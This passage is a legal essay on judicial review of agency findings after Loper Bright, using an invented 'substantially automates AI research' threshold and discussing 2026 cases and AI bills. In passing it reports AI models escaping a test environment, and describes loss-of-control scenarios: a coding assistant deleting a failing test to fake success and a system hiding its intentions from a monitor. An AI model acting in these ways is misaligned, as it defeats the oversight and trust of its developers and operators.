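The agency in *State Farm* had also reversed its position, and the Court required it to explain why. An AI agency that kept replacing its tests would face this requirement often. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of vaping products complained that the Food and Drug Administration had asked for one kind of evidence and then demanded another. The Court largely sided with the FDA, finding its decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. But it repeated that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider how people had relied on the old position. An AI agency that had told developers it would count research hours would have to acknowledge and justify a switch to measuring speed, and consider how developers had relied on the earlier test.

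This review can be strict even on a technical subject. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), decided the day before *Loper Bright*, five justices temporarily blocked a plan to reduce pollution that drifts between states. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but litigation had paused its application to 12 of them. The majority thought the agency had not adequately explained why the same limits made sense for the remaining states. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that the agency's method did not appear to depend on the number of states.

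### Legal choices presented as science

As first released, the majority opinion in *Ohio v. EPA* also confused nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The mistake did not affect the result, but it illustrates a concern many scholars have about *Loper Bright*.

Kumar (2025) argues in *Scientific and Technical Expertise After Loper Bright* that *Loper Bright* forces generalist judges to deal with scientific concepts they are ill-equipped to understand. In Kumar's account, the decision separated legal expertise from scientific expertise, giving no deference to legal expertise and treating scientific expertise as having only the power to persuade. Kumar expects heavier workloads or, worse, judges who fall back on partisan preferences.

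Kumar recommends that Congress expressly delegate interpretive authority where the Constitution allows it, or let appeals courts hire neutral experts. An expert could explain to the judges why a system that writes 80% of the code might make research no more than 1.25 times as fast, but could not tell them whether Congress meant the threshold to measure the share of code written or the speed of research.

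Kumar's concern is statutory interpretation. Courts can still defer to an agency's scientific and technical judgments, as the law firm Foley Hoag points out in its commentary *Does Loper Bright Mean the End of Deference to Agency Expertise?* But some interpretations depend on technical facts. For example, an agency might argue that "automates" must refer to research hours because counts of AI-written code are unreliable. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working*, it is uncertain how much respect a court owes this kind of interpretation.

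Other critics worry that agencies will exploit the deference they still get. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* discusses law professor Nielson's warning that agencies may present policy choices as science. It says arbitrary-and-capricious review may still catch the worst cases, most likely when the claimed science conflicts with another factor the agency must consider, such as cost.

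The D.C. Circuit found a related error in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The agency had to predict how lobster fishing would affect North Atlantic right whales. Where the data were uncertain, it relied on worst-case assumptions because it thought the law required it to give an endangered species the benefit of the doubt. The court held that the law did not require this and that the agency should have predicted what was likely. The agency's seemingly scientific estimates therefore depended on a mistake about the statute.

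Some hidden choices are about policy rather than law, such as the assumption in *Baltimore Gas*, which the Supreme Court called a "policy judgment". Courts defer to policy judgments too if the agency has the authority to make them and gives good reasons. An agency gains much more by disguising a legal choice than a policy one, because the court would otherwise decide the legal question de novo. A judge can look for a disguised legal choice by asking whether the experts would still disagree if they accepted all the same measurements. If they would, the rest of their dispute may be about what the statute measures.

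### A test score, a speed estimate and a forecast

The agency in the running example might make three further technical claims about system X, each of which needs a different record.

Suppose first that the agency gives system X 100 research tasks and it completes 60 on the first attempt. The score is a historical fact. To support it, the agency would have to keep the tasks, the instructions, the limits on time and computing power, and the results of every run, including failed ones. It would also need some evidence that the answers were not in the system's training data. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of research tasks of that kind, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way:

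1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The number of attempts is a choice of measure. If system X had a 60% chance of completing each task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would be

1 − 0.40³ = 0.936

so the agency could report either 60% or about 94%. (In practice the second figure would be lower, because a system that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again.) The higher figure is fair if a computer can pick out the successful attempt. If a researcher has to read all three answers to find the good one, the agency is counting some of that person's work as automation. Whether the statute allows this depends on the meaning of "automates", which is for the court.

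Next, suppose the agency estimates that the laboratory's research now goes 1.4 times as fast as before. This conflicts with the agency's own time logs, which limit the gain to 1.25 if the staff do the same mix of work. Unless the order explains the discrepancy, the developer can argue that it contradicts the evidence, which is one of the *State Farm* grounds. The agency might show that cheap code has changed which experiments people run. Or it might find that only part of the gain came from system X. If comparable laboratories without the system became 1.2 times as fast over the same period, the remaining gain is

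1.4 / 1.2 ≈ 1.17

which is consistent with the logs. The record therefore needs a baseline from before the system arrived, a comparison group and some account of other causes, such as new chips or extra staff. It should also show how much the estimate moves under other reasonable methods, since METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The agency must choose what to count as research output. The laboratory might run 40% more experiments each month while its models improve only 10% faster. Choosing between these measures depends on whether "AI research" in the statute refers to the activity or to its results, and a statistician has no special authority on that. The choice will nevertheless look technical if the agency's report calls one of them "the standard metric of research speed".

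Finally, suppose the agency forecasts system X's share of research hours a year from now. The share was 10% a year ago and is 20% today. Several ordinary methods fit those two figures:

| Assumption | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|
| The share rises by 10 percentage points a year | 30% |
| The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100% | 36% |
| The share doubles every year | 40% |

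For the S-shaped curve, the ratio of automated to human hours rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Another rise by the same factor gives 9:16, which means 36% of hours would be automated. If the legal threshold were one third of research hours, the outcome of the case would depend on which curve was used.

Under *Baltimore Gas*, a court would defer to a reasonable choice among these curves if the agency explained it and admitted how little it could infer from two figures. The developer would do better to attack the legal assumptions behind the forecast, which the court would review without deferring to the agency. If the agency picked the steepest curve because it was safer to overestimate, the developer could cite the lobster case and ask where the statute allows that caution. It could also argue that the present tense of "automates" rules out forecasts.

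A court judges a forecast by what the agency knew when it decided, so later events that prove the forecast wrong do not by themselves make it arbitrary. If the share had reached only 22% by the time of the hearing, the developer would usually have to ask the agency to reopen the matter.

### Hesai and DJI

The closest cases involving technology companies concern government findings that a company threatens national security. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listing bars a company from Defense Department contracts and discourages others from dealing with it. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared listing to a scarlet letter. A company can qualify for the list as a "military-civil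 fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", which is about as vague as "substantially automates AI research".

*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in July 2025, concerned a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars detect objects. The Pentagon offered three pieces of evidence that lidar has military uses. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman found only one of them useful, an online article about lidar's military applications that also suggested a link between Hesai and a supplier of electronics to the Chinese military. Friedman held that the article and other evidence in the record were enough to support the Pentagon's finding.

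Judge Friedman reached a similar result two months later in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about the world's largest maker of civilian drones. ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist* reports that Friedman rejected the claim that Chinese ministries directly controlled the company. But he accepted that its drones had "substantial theoretical and actual military application" and that state subsidies connected it to China's security apparatus. He considered DJI's policy against military use irrelevant.

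That last ruling was about the statute, because whether a company that forbids military use of its drones can still be a "contributor" depends on what Congress meant by the word. Whether armies can use DJI's drones is a factual question on which the Pentagon has expertise. Friedman's answer made that factual question much easier for the government, which needed to show only what the drones could do, not how DJI wanted people to use them.

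National security explains part of the deference in these two cases. After the DJI ruling, the law firm White & Case advised clients that a challenger needs the right factual record and early preparation to overcome that deference. The decisions do not show how the same judge would have treated a single online article in a dispute about food labeling, for example.

In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed the *Hesai* decision. The court recognized for the first time a constitutional right to due process before these designations become final, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), published by Akin, the law firm that represented Hesai. Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, reports that the Pentagon had listed Hesai in January 2024 without warning or a chance to respond. An American AI developer would probably have at least as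 strong a claim to be heard. If heard, the developer of system X could submit its 12.5% estimate.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided on August 14, the D.C. Circuit affirmed Friedman's ruling in part and reversed it in part. According to DroneLife (2026), the court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Secretary's belief that DJI contributes to the Chinese defense industrial base. It sent that issue back to the district court, which may now examine the classified record for support. The government therefore needed a reason even on a question of national security, although it may not have to publish it.

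DJI is still on the list. The Pentagon listed it again in June 2026 for additional reasons, and the appeals court did not decide whether those reasons are sufficient.

### Anthropic and "supply chain risk"

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is closer to the AI example, because the government's finding concerned how an AI model might behave. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, demanded a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant "supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal.

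A 2018 procurement law defines that term as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covered only hostile actors. On September 25, the court ruled against the company 2–1.

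The majority interpreted the definition independently. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that surrounding words such as "sabotage" limit the definition to subversive acts carried out by deception.

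The majority then accepted the department's assessment of the risk, which it thought had ample support. The main facts were that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court replied that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. The statute also required the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The court accepted his decision to make a clean break instead of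 examining every contractor's use of Claude.

According to CCIA, the majority said it owed the department "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". That helps explain why the judges accepted the department's doubts about whether Claude would keep working. It explains less about their broad reading of "manipulate", which they reached by analyzing the words and structure of the definition. But that reading contributed much to the outcome, because Anthropic openly restricts what Claude does and so had little left to dispute.

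A parallel case supports this view. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California set aside a second designation, which the department had made at the same time under a different law with a narrower definition of supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. The same dispute produced opposite results under the two statutes, but the definitions explain only part of the difference. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and called the government's justification an "empty invocation of national security". The D.C. Circuit found no retaliation.

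Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the designation remains in effect until the court acts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favorable to the executive branch.

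An agency regulating system X could expect this extra deference for only some of its conclusions. It could cite the Anthropic decision if it had to decide whether a laboratory's next model would endanger the country. But a finding that system X has taken over 20% of research hours is not an assessment of national security, even if Congress passed the statute for security reasons, so the agency would have to defend that figure with its time logs.

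## Drafting the threshold so that the intended body decides

Congress could settle most of the disputes over system X in advance with more careful wording. The invented statute uses a bare standard, so a court decides what the standard means, and it is unclear who decides how it applies. The table compares this wording with six alternatives. The first five give the agency or Congress more control over the threshold, and the last gives the whole question to a court.

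| Tool | Sample wording | Whom it favors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare standard | "a system that substantially automates AI research" | Courts | Nobody knows the threshold until a court rules |
| Numerical measure | "a system that does work that took at least 25% of the laboratory's research hours in 2026" | Congress on the threshold, the agency on the facts | The number goes out of date |
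| Finding | "if the Secretary finds that a system substantially automates AI research" | The agency on the facts, and perhaps on their application | The duty starts only after a finding |
| Official judgment | "a system that, in the judgment of the Secretary, substantially automates AI research" | The agency | Developers cannot easily predict the judgment |
| Power to define | "as the Secretary defines that term by regulation" | The agency, on the threshold itself | Writing a rule takes months or years |
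| Conclusive findings | "The Secretary's determination is conclusive if supported by substantial evidence" | The agency on application | Courts leave some mistakes in place |
| De novo review | "The court shall decide de novo whether the system substantially automates AI research" | Usually the developer | Judges repeat the technical work |

### Numbers, findings and judgments

A number leaves a court little to interpret, but a developer may be able to work around it. Suppose the threshold is 25% of current research hours and a system has taken over 250 of every 1,000. If the laboratory starts to record 100 hours of staff meetings as research, the share drops below the threshold:

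250 / 1,100 = 22.7%

The sample wording prevents this by fixing the baseline in 2026. But by 2031 the laboratory may do kinds of research it did not do in 2026, in which case the baseline will measure the wrong thing.

The next two tools resemble statutes that the Supreme Court cited in a *Loper Bright* footnote as leaving agencies some flexibility. One is the power plant provision from *Michigan v. EPA*, which applies "if the Administrator finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary". An AI statute that borrowed only the verb "finds" would give its agency less flexibility, because "substantially automates" leaves less room for policy than "appropriate". The agency could expect deference on whether system X's 20% of research hours is considerable, but a court would probably still decide whether "substantially" means "to a considerable degree" or "in the main".

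The footnote's other example comes from the Clean Water Act, which requires stricter pollution limits whenever, "in the judgment of" the EPA's Administrator, discharges would interfere with certain water quality standards. With this wording, the court asks whether the official's judgment was reasonable, not whether it was right. The official must still judge the question in the statute. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons that had little to do with whether the gases endangered anyone. The Court held that the word "judgment" is not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text".

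Congress can give the agency even more discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Court considered a law that let the director of the Central Intelligence Agency dismiss an employee whenever the director "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". It held that this wording left judges no standard to apply under the APA, although a dismissed employee could still bring constitutional claims. A law covering "any system the Secretary deems dangerous" might have the same result, but most companies would oppose it.

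### Letting the agency define the term

The clearest way to let an agency set the threshold is to tell it to define the term. *Loper Bright* cites two statutes that do this. One, 42 U.S.C. 5846(a)(2), closely resembles the AI example because it also lets the agency define a term of degree. It requires officers of nuclear companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate".

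The Commission's definition, a loss of safety function that causes a "major reduction" in the protection of public health and safety, replaces one word of degree with another. An AI agency could do the same, for example by defining "substantially automates" as "takes over a major share of research hours". Courts could then also defer to the agency's reading of its own definition. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which *Loper Bright* did not overrule, allows this if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, the agency's reading is reasonable, and the question falls within its expertise. But such a definition would give developers little certainty.

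The other statute exempts home-care workers from minimum wage and overtime rules if they provide "companionship services" to people who cannot care for themselves, as the Secretary of Labor defines those terms. In 2013 the Labor Department limited the exemption to companions who spent no more than 20% of their hours on care such as dressing and feeding. A judge could not have derived that figure from the word "companionship", but the department could choose it because Congress had told it to define the term.

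Courts still check that the definition fits the term. A similar clause lets the Labor Secretary "define and delimit" which executive and professional employees are exempt from overtime. The department has long required a minimum salary for the exemption, although the statute mentions only the capacity in which employees work. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), a fast-food operator argued that the salary requirement went beyond the statute. The Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum of $684 a week because Congress had expressly delegated the definition and salary is a plausible sign of an executive job. But it warned that if a proxy often gives a different result from the statute's own test, the department is replacing that test. Two months later, a federal judge in Texas set aside an increase to $1,128 a week, partly for that reason.

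An AI agency with the power to define "substantially automates AI research" could face the same limit. It might want to measure automation by the share of code written by AI, because laboratories already count it. If that proxy put system X at 80% instead of 20%, a developer would argue that it no longer defined the statutory term.

### How Congress reset "substantially limits"

Congress has already had to correct the courts' reading of "substantially" in one statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The Act protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, but it originally left the phrase undefined.

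In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), twin sisters with severe myopia sued the airline for refusing to hire them as pilots. The Supreme Court held that a court must judge the limitation with glasses on, so the sisters had no disability because they saw normally with glasses. It also observed that Congress had given no agency the power to interpret "disability". In *Toyota v. Williams* (2002), which concerned an assembly-line worker with carpal tunnel syndrome, the Court found "substantially" defined in a dictionary as "considerable" and "to a large degree", and concluded that an impairment must prevent or severely restrict activities of central importance to most people's daily lives.

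Congress rejected both decisions in the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, but it kept the words "substantially limits". It made three changes around them:

- It told courts to interpret the definition in favor of broad coverage.
- It told them to ignore the help a person gets from medicine or devices, except ordinary glasses and contact lenses.
- It confirmed that three federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, could make rules implementing the definition of disability.

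The Commission's 2011 rules provide that "substantially limits" is not a demanding standard. They list conditions, such as deafness and epilepsy, that will nearly always meet it, but they do not set a percentage.

A drafter could treat "substantially automates" the same way. One sentence could specify that "substantially" does not mean "most", which would defeat the developer's best legal argument. Another could specify whether the agency should count staff time spent checking the system's work, much as the 2008 Act specifies whether courts should count the effect of medicine. In the running example, subtracting 50 hours of checking would cut system X's share from 20% to 15%.

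Congress passed the 2008 Act nine years after *Sutton*. It would need to act much faster on AI, because a court's misreading could last through several generations of models.

### Clauses on court review

Many statutes make an agency's findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, but drafters often limit the clause to "findings of fact", which leaves open whether it covers the mixed question. The Federal Trade Commission Act makes the Commission's findings "as to the facts" conclusive if supported by evidence. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said that courts decide how legal standards apply to those facts, with some deference to the Commission. *Urias-Orellana* gave a similar clause in immigration law a wider effect, largely because of that clause's history.

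A new AI statute would have no such history, so it should cover the mixed question expressly: "The Secretary's determination that a system substantially automates AI research, including the application of that term to the facts, is conclusive if supported by substantial evidence." A court could still reject the agency's reading of "substantially". To prevent that, Congress would also need to authorize the Secretary to define the term.

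Congress can also require de novo review. The Freedom of Information Act has courts decide de novo whether an agency may withhold a record, and it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Even so, courts give considerable weight to officials' sworn statements when the record concerns national security. Congress expected the two main financial market regulators to disagree about where their powers divide, so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it told the D.C. Circuit to resolve certain disputes between them without deferring to either. Justice Kagan cited that provision in her *Loper Bright* dissent as evidence that Congress knows how to rule out deference.

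A de novo clause suits a legislator who distrusts the agency more than the courts. But if the agency and the developer disagree about whether the share is 20% or 12.5%, a judge has to choose between two experts, with no technical staff to help.

### The FRONTIER Act

The 2026 federal bills use several of these tools but usually leave some questions open. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

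The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model "upon finding" an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
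3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court may set it aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law".

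After *Loper Bright*, the most important part of that standard is its last six words, which let the court correct any error of law. The bill gives the Secretary no express power to define "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The government could argue that a risk is "present" as soon as a model could cause a disaster, even if the disaster is years away. The developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" redundant. A court would probably decide that question itself and defer only on whether the evidence meets the standard.

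Before System X could trigger an order, the Secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that it would contribute, in one of the ways the bill lists, to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Automating research would not meet that requirement by itself.

If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the department must apply them and include the results. This would give a court something concrete to review. But the emergency provisions do not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a cautious Secretary might avoid publishing ones whose results could later contradict an order.

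Other parts of the bill delegate more clearly. Within 180 days, an Under Secretary must make rules with criteria for a "substantial modification", which triggers a new public report on a model. The statutory definition refers to a "significant change" in how a developer deploys the model, so the Under Secretary could decide how large a change must be to count as significant. But a rule that covered purely internal changes might conflict with the definition, because "deploy" in the bill means making the model available to others. The Under Secretary can also make a rule raising the threshold of 10^26 operations, but cannot lower it. This restriction is odd because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute.

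The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A clause like this can keep other departments out, but it also removes powers the government might otherwise have. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) makes a related complaint about a different draft, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim says that draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

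Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is not formally on the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Parts of the July text would have overridden stronger state laws. The new version no longer does this, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Two broader proposals for Commerce

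Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, which would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, so the agency would make the first decision in every case.

The other, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would come closest to regulating automated AI research directly. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

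Under the invented statute, the agency must show that a system already "substantially automates" research. Under the SAFE AI Act, the word "specified" would let CAISI require, for example, that a person approve each experiment, and the main factual dispute would be whether the developer complied. The developer could still argue that a particular requirement went beyond "meaningful human oversight".

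The wording may change. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The sponsors released a discussion draft about two weeks later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

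The Kill Switch bill would require the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule every year. A developer could dispute how much the word "update" allows. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement covered only moderate changes, so the Federal Communications Commission could not exempt most long-distance companies from filing their rates. The bill initially covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. Lowering that minimum to $400 million looks like an update, but lowering it to $1 million might not.

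This power does not extend to "covered incident", the term that triggers an order. One kind of covered incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A broad reading would include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look correct. Another is a system concealing an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism, and a judge might have to decide what it means for software to have an intention. The Secretary would therefore have more discretion over which companies the law covers than over what counts as an emergency.

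The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order, but the bill sets no standard of review. The court would presumably apply the APA's defaults, deciding for itself what "loss-of-control scenario" means and deferring to the government on what the system did. The bill also does not require the order to include reasons. If the company asks the Secretary to reconsider and gets no answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The government could then struggle to defend the order, because it could not supply the missing reasons in court.

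### Bans and reporting

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would define superintelligence very broadly. The term would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under a second test, it would also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

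Anyone who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce it, but the sponsors' summary mentions neither a power to define the term nor a standard of review. A prosecutor could argue that leading models already pass the first test, since they outperform most people on many tasks. The defense would ask which tasks count and whether "human" means an average person or an expert. A court would decide both questions without deferring to the government.

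The sponsors announced the bill before releasing its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted in September. No full text appears to be public yet for that bill or for Representative Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's bill from CNBC's account of a summary. The bill would ban self-improving models and models that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, and a new federal agency would license the training of models. Most disputes would be about the agency's rule if the final text lets the agency define "recursively self-improve", and about the words of the statute if it does not.

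The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, now in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids these disputes because it contains no threshold. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could agree to test a new frontier model only if the developer accepted the disclosure duties, and the test would have to assess whether the model can conduct AI research on its own.

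A developer would have little reason to sue over this bill, but it could still help an agency in later lawsuits. After collecting several years of comparable figures, the agency would find it easier to choose a threshold and defend a finding about one laboratory. However, a company that dislikes the disclosures can decline the testing agreement.

### Nondelegation

Three doctrines limit Congress's power to delegate these decisions to an agency. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an intelligible principle when it delegates power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers used it to attack a program that charges telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, schools and others. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise an amount "sufficient" to support the program and had described which services should qualify, but it had set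 no numerical limit on the total charge.

The Court rejected, by six votes to three, the challengers' argument that a power to raise revenue needs a numerical limit. Justice Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, because the Commission may not collect more than the program needs. A number would not necessarily restrain an agency better, since Congress could set it absurdly high. The Court had taken a similar view in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), when it upheld a power to set air quality standards even though Congress had not specified how much pollution is too much.

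Congress could therefore probably let an agency set the percentage in an AI statute. The delegation would be safer if the statute also stated its purpose and some factors, for example by requiring the agency to set the threshold "at the level needed to keep people able to detect and correct errors in AI research". The three dissenters would have enforced a stricter limit, so drafters who want the law to survive a change in the Court have another reason to include such language.

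### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal.

The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law that lets the President "regulate" imports, and six justices held that the law did not authorize them. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency powers or foreign affairs from it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not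 apply to foreign affairs. He had suggested this the year before in *Consumers' Research*, where he also mentioned national security.

An agency that halted AI development on security grounds therefore could not be sure whether a court would apply the doctrine. A drafter can largely remove the problem by stating the power plainly. "The Secretary may prohibit the development of a successor model" is much safer than a general power to "ensure the safe development of AI". The SAFE AI Act's reported power to limit the growth of capabilities is fairly explicit. A court might still ask whether a power over "levels" of human oversight includes a complete ban on automated research.

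### Vagueness and prison terms

The Constitution also forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties and business regulations. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that businesses can study the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. A law is also more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if it requires that the defendant acted knowingly.

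On these criteria, the ban on superintelligence is the most exposed of the 2026 proposals because it combines long prison terms with a comparison between machines and people that experts dispute. The FRONTIER Act's criminal provision carries up to 10 years in prison but is much less vague, because it applies only to someone who willfully violates an emergency order. The order must identify the model and describe the restriction, so the company knows what it must stop doing.

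That approach has its own weakness. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The law barred direct court review of a temporary ban, but the Court read it to let a defendant challenge the ban in a criminal trial, and relied on that reading in upholding the law.

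The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final order exists, except on constitutional grounds. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days without a final order, an executive charged with violating it might never be able to argue that the Secretary had misread the statute. In response, the government could point to the hearing inside the department. Adding a sentence that lets criminal defendants contest the order would be simpler than litigating the point.

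### Agency judgment or fixed rules

The best argument for agency judgment is that AI capabilities change faster than statutes do. Any percentage that Congress picks in 2027 may look too high or too low by 2029, and the right test may not exist yet. An agency can also respond to attempted evasion, such as relabeling meetings as research.

Speed is less of an advantage than it seems. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. A numerical threshold in a statute, by contrast, can apply on the day the law takes effect.

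Fixed rules also protect developers against changes of administration. The net neutrality rules changed three times in nine years while courts deferred to the Federal Communications Commission. An AI agency with an express power to define "substantially" could legally change its definition about as often, if it gave reasons each time. The President can remove the Secretary of Commerce at will, so the White House can influence any decision left to the Secretary's judgment. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and then find that a new Secretary has lowered the threshold.

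Louis Kaplow, a law professor, argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write and vague standards cost more to apply, so precision is worth the expense when a law applies often. Some precision would be worth the expense even in a law that covers only five laboratories, because each laboratory would have to apply the law to every new model, long before any official did, and a mistake could stop its main business.

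A combination seems better than either extreme. Congress could settle the questions that do not depend on changing technology by specifying that the measure is research hours, that coding counts as research, and that work still counts if people check it. It could set an initial threshold of 25% and let the agency move it by rule between, say, 15% and 40%. It could then make the agency's determination about each system conclusive if supported by substantial evidence. The range would limit how far a new administration could move the threshold and would supply the boundary that the nondelegation doctrine requires.

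This wording would be hard to pass, because legislators would have to agree on a measure and a range. "Substantially" is easier to pass because a member who wants to stop automated research and a member who wants to exempt every current model can both vote for it, each expecting it to mean something different. An agency would probably have resolved that disagreement under *Chevron*, but if Congress now passes the vague word without delegating its meaning, a court will probably have to.

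## One determination reviewed under three versions of the statute

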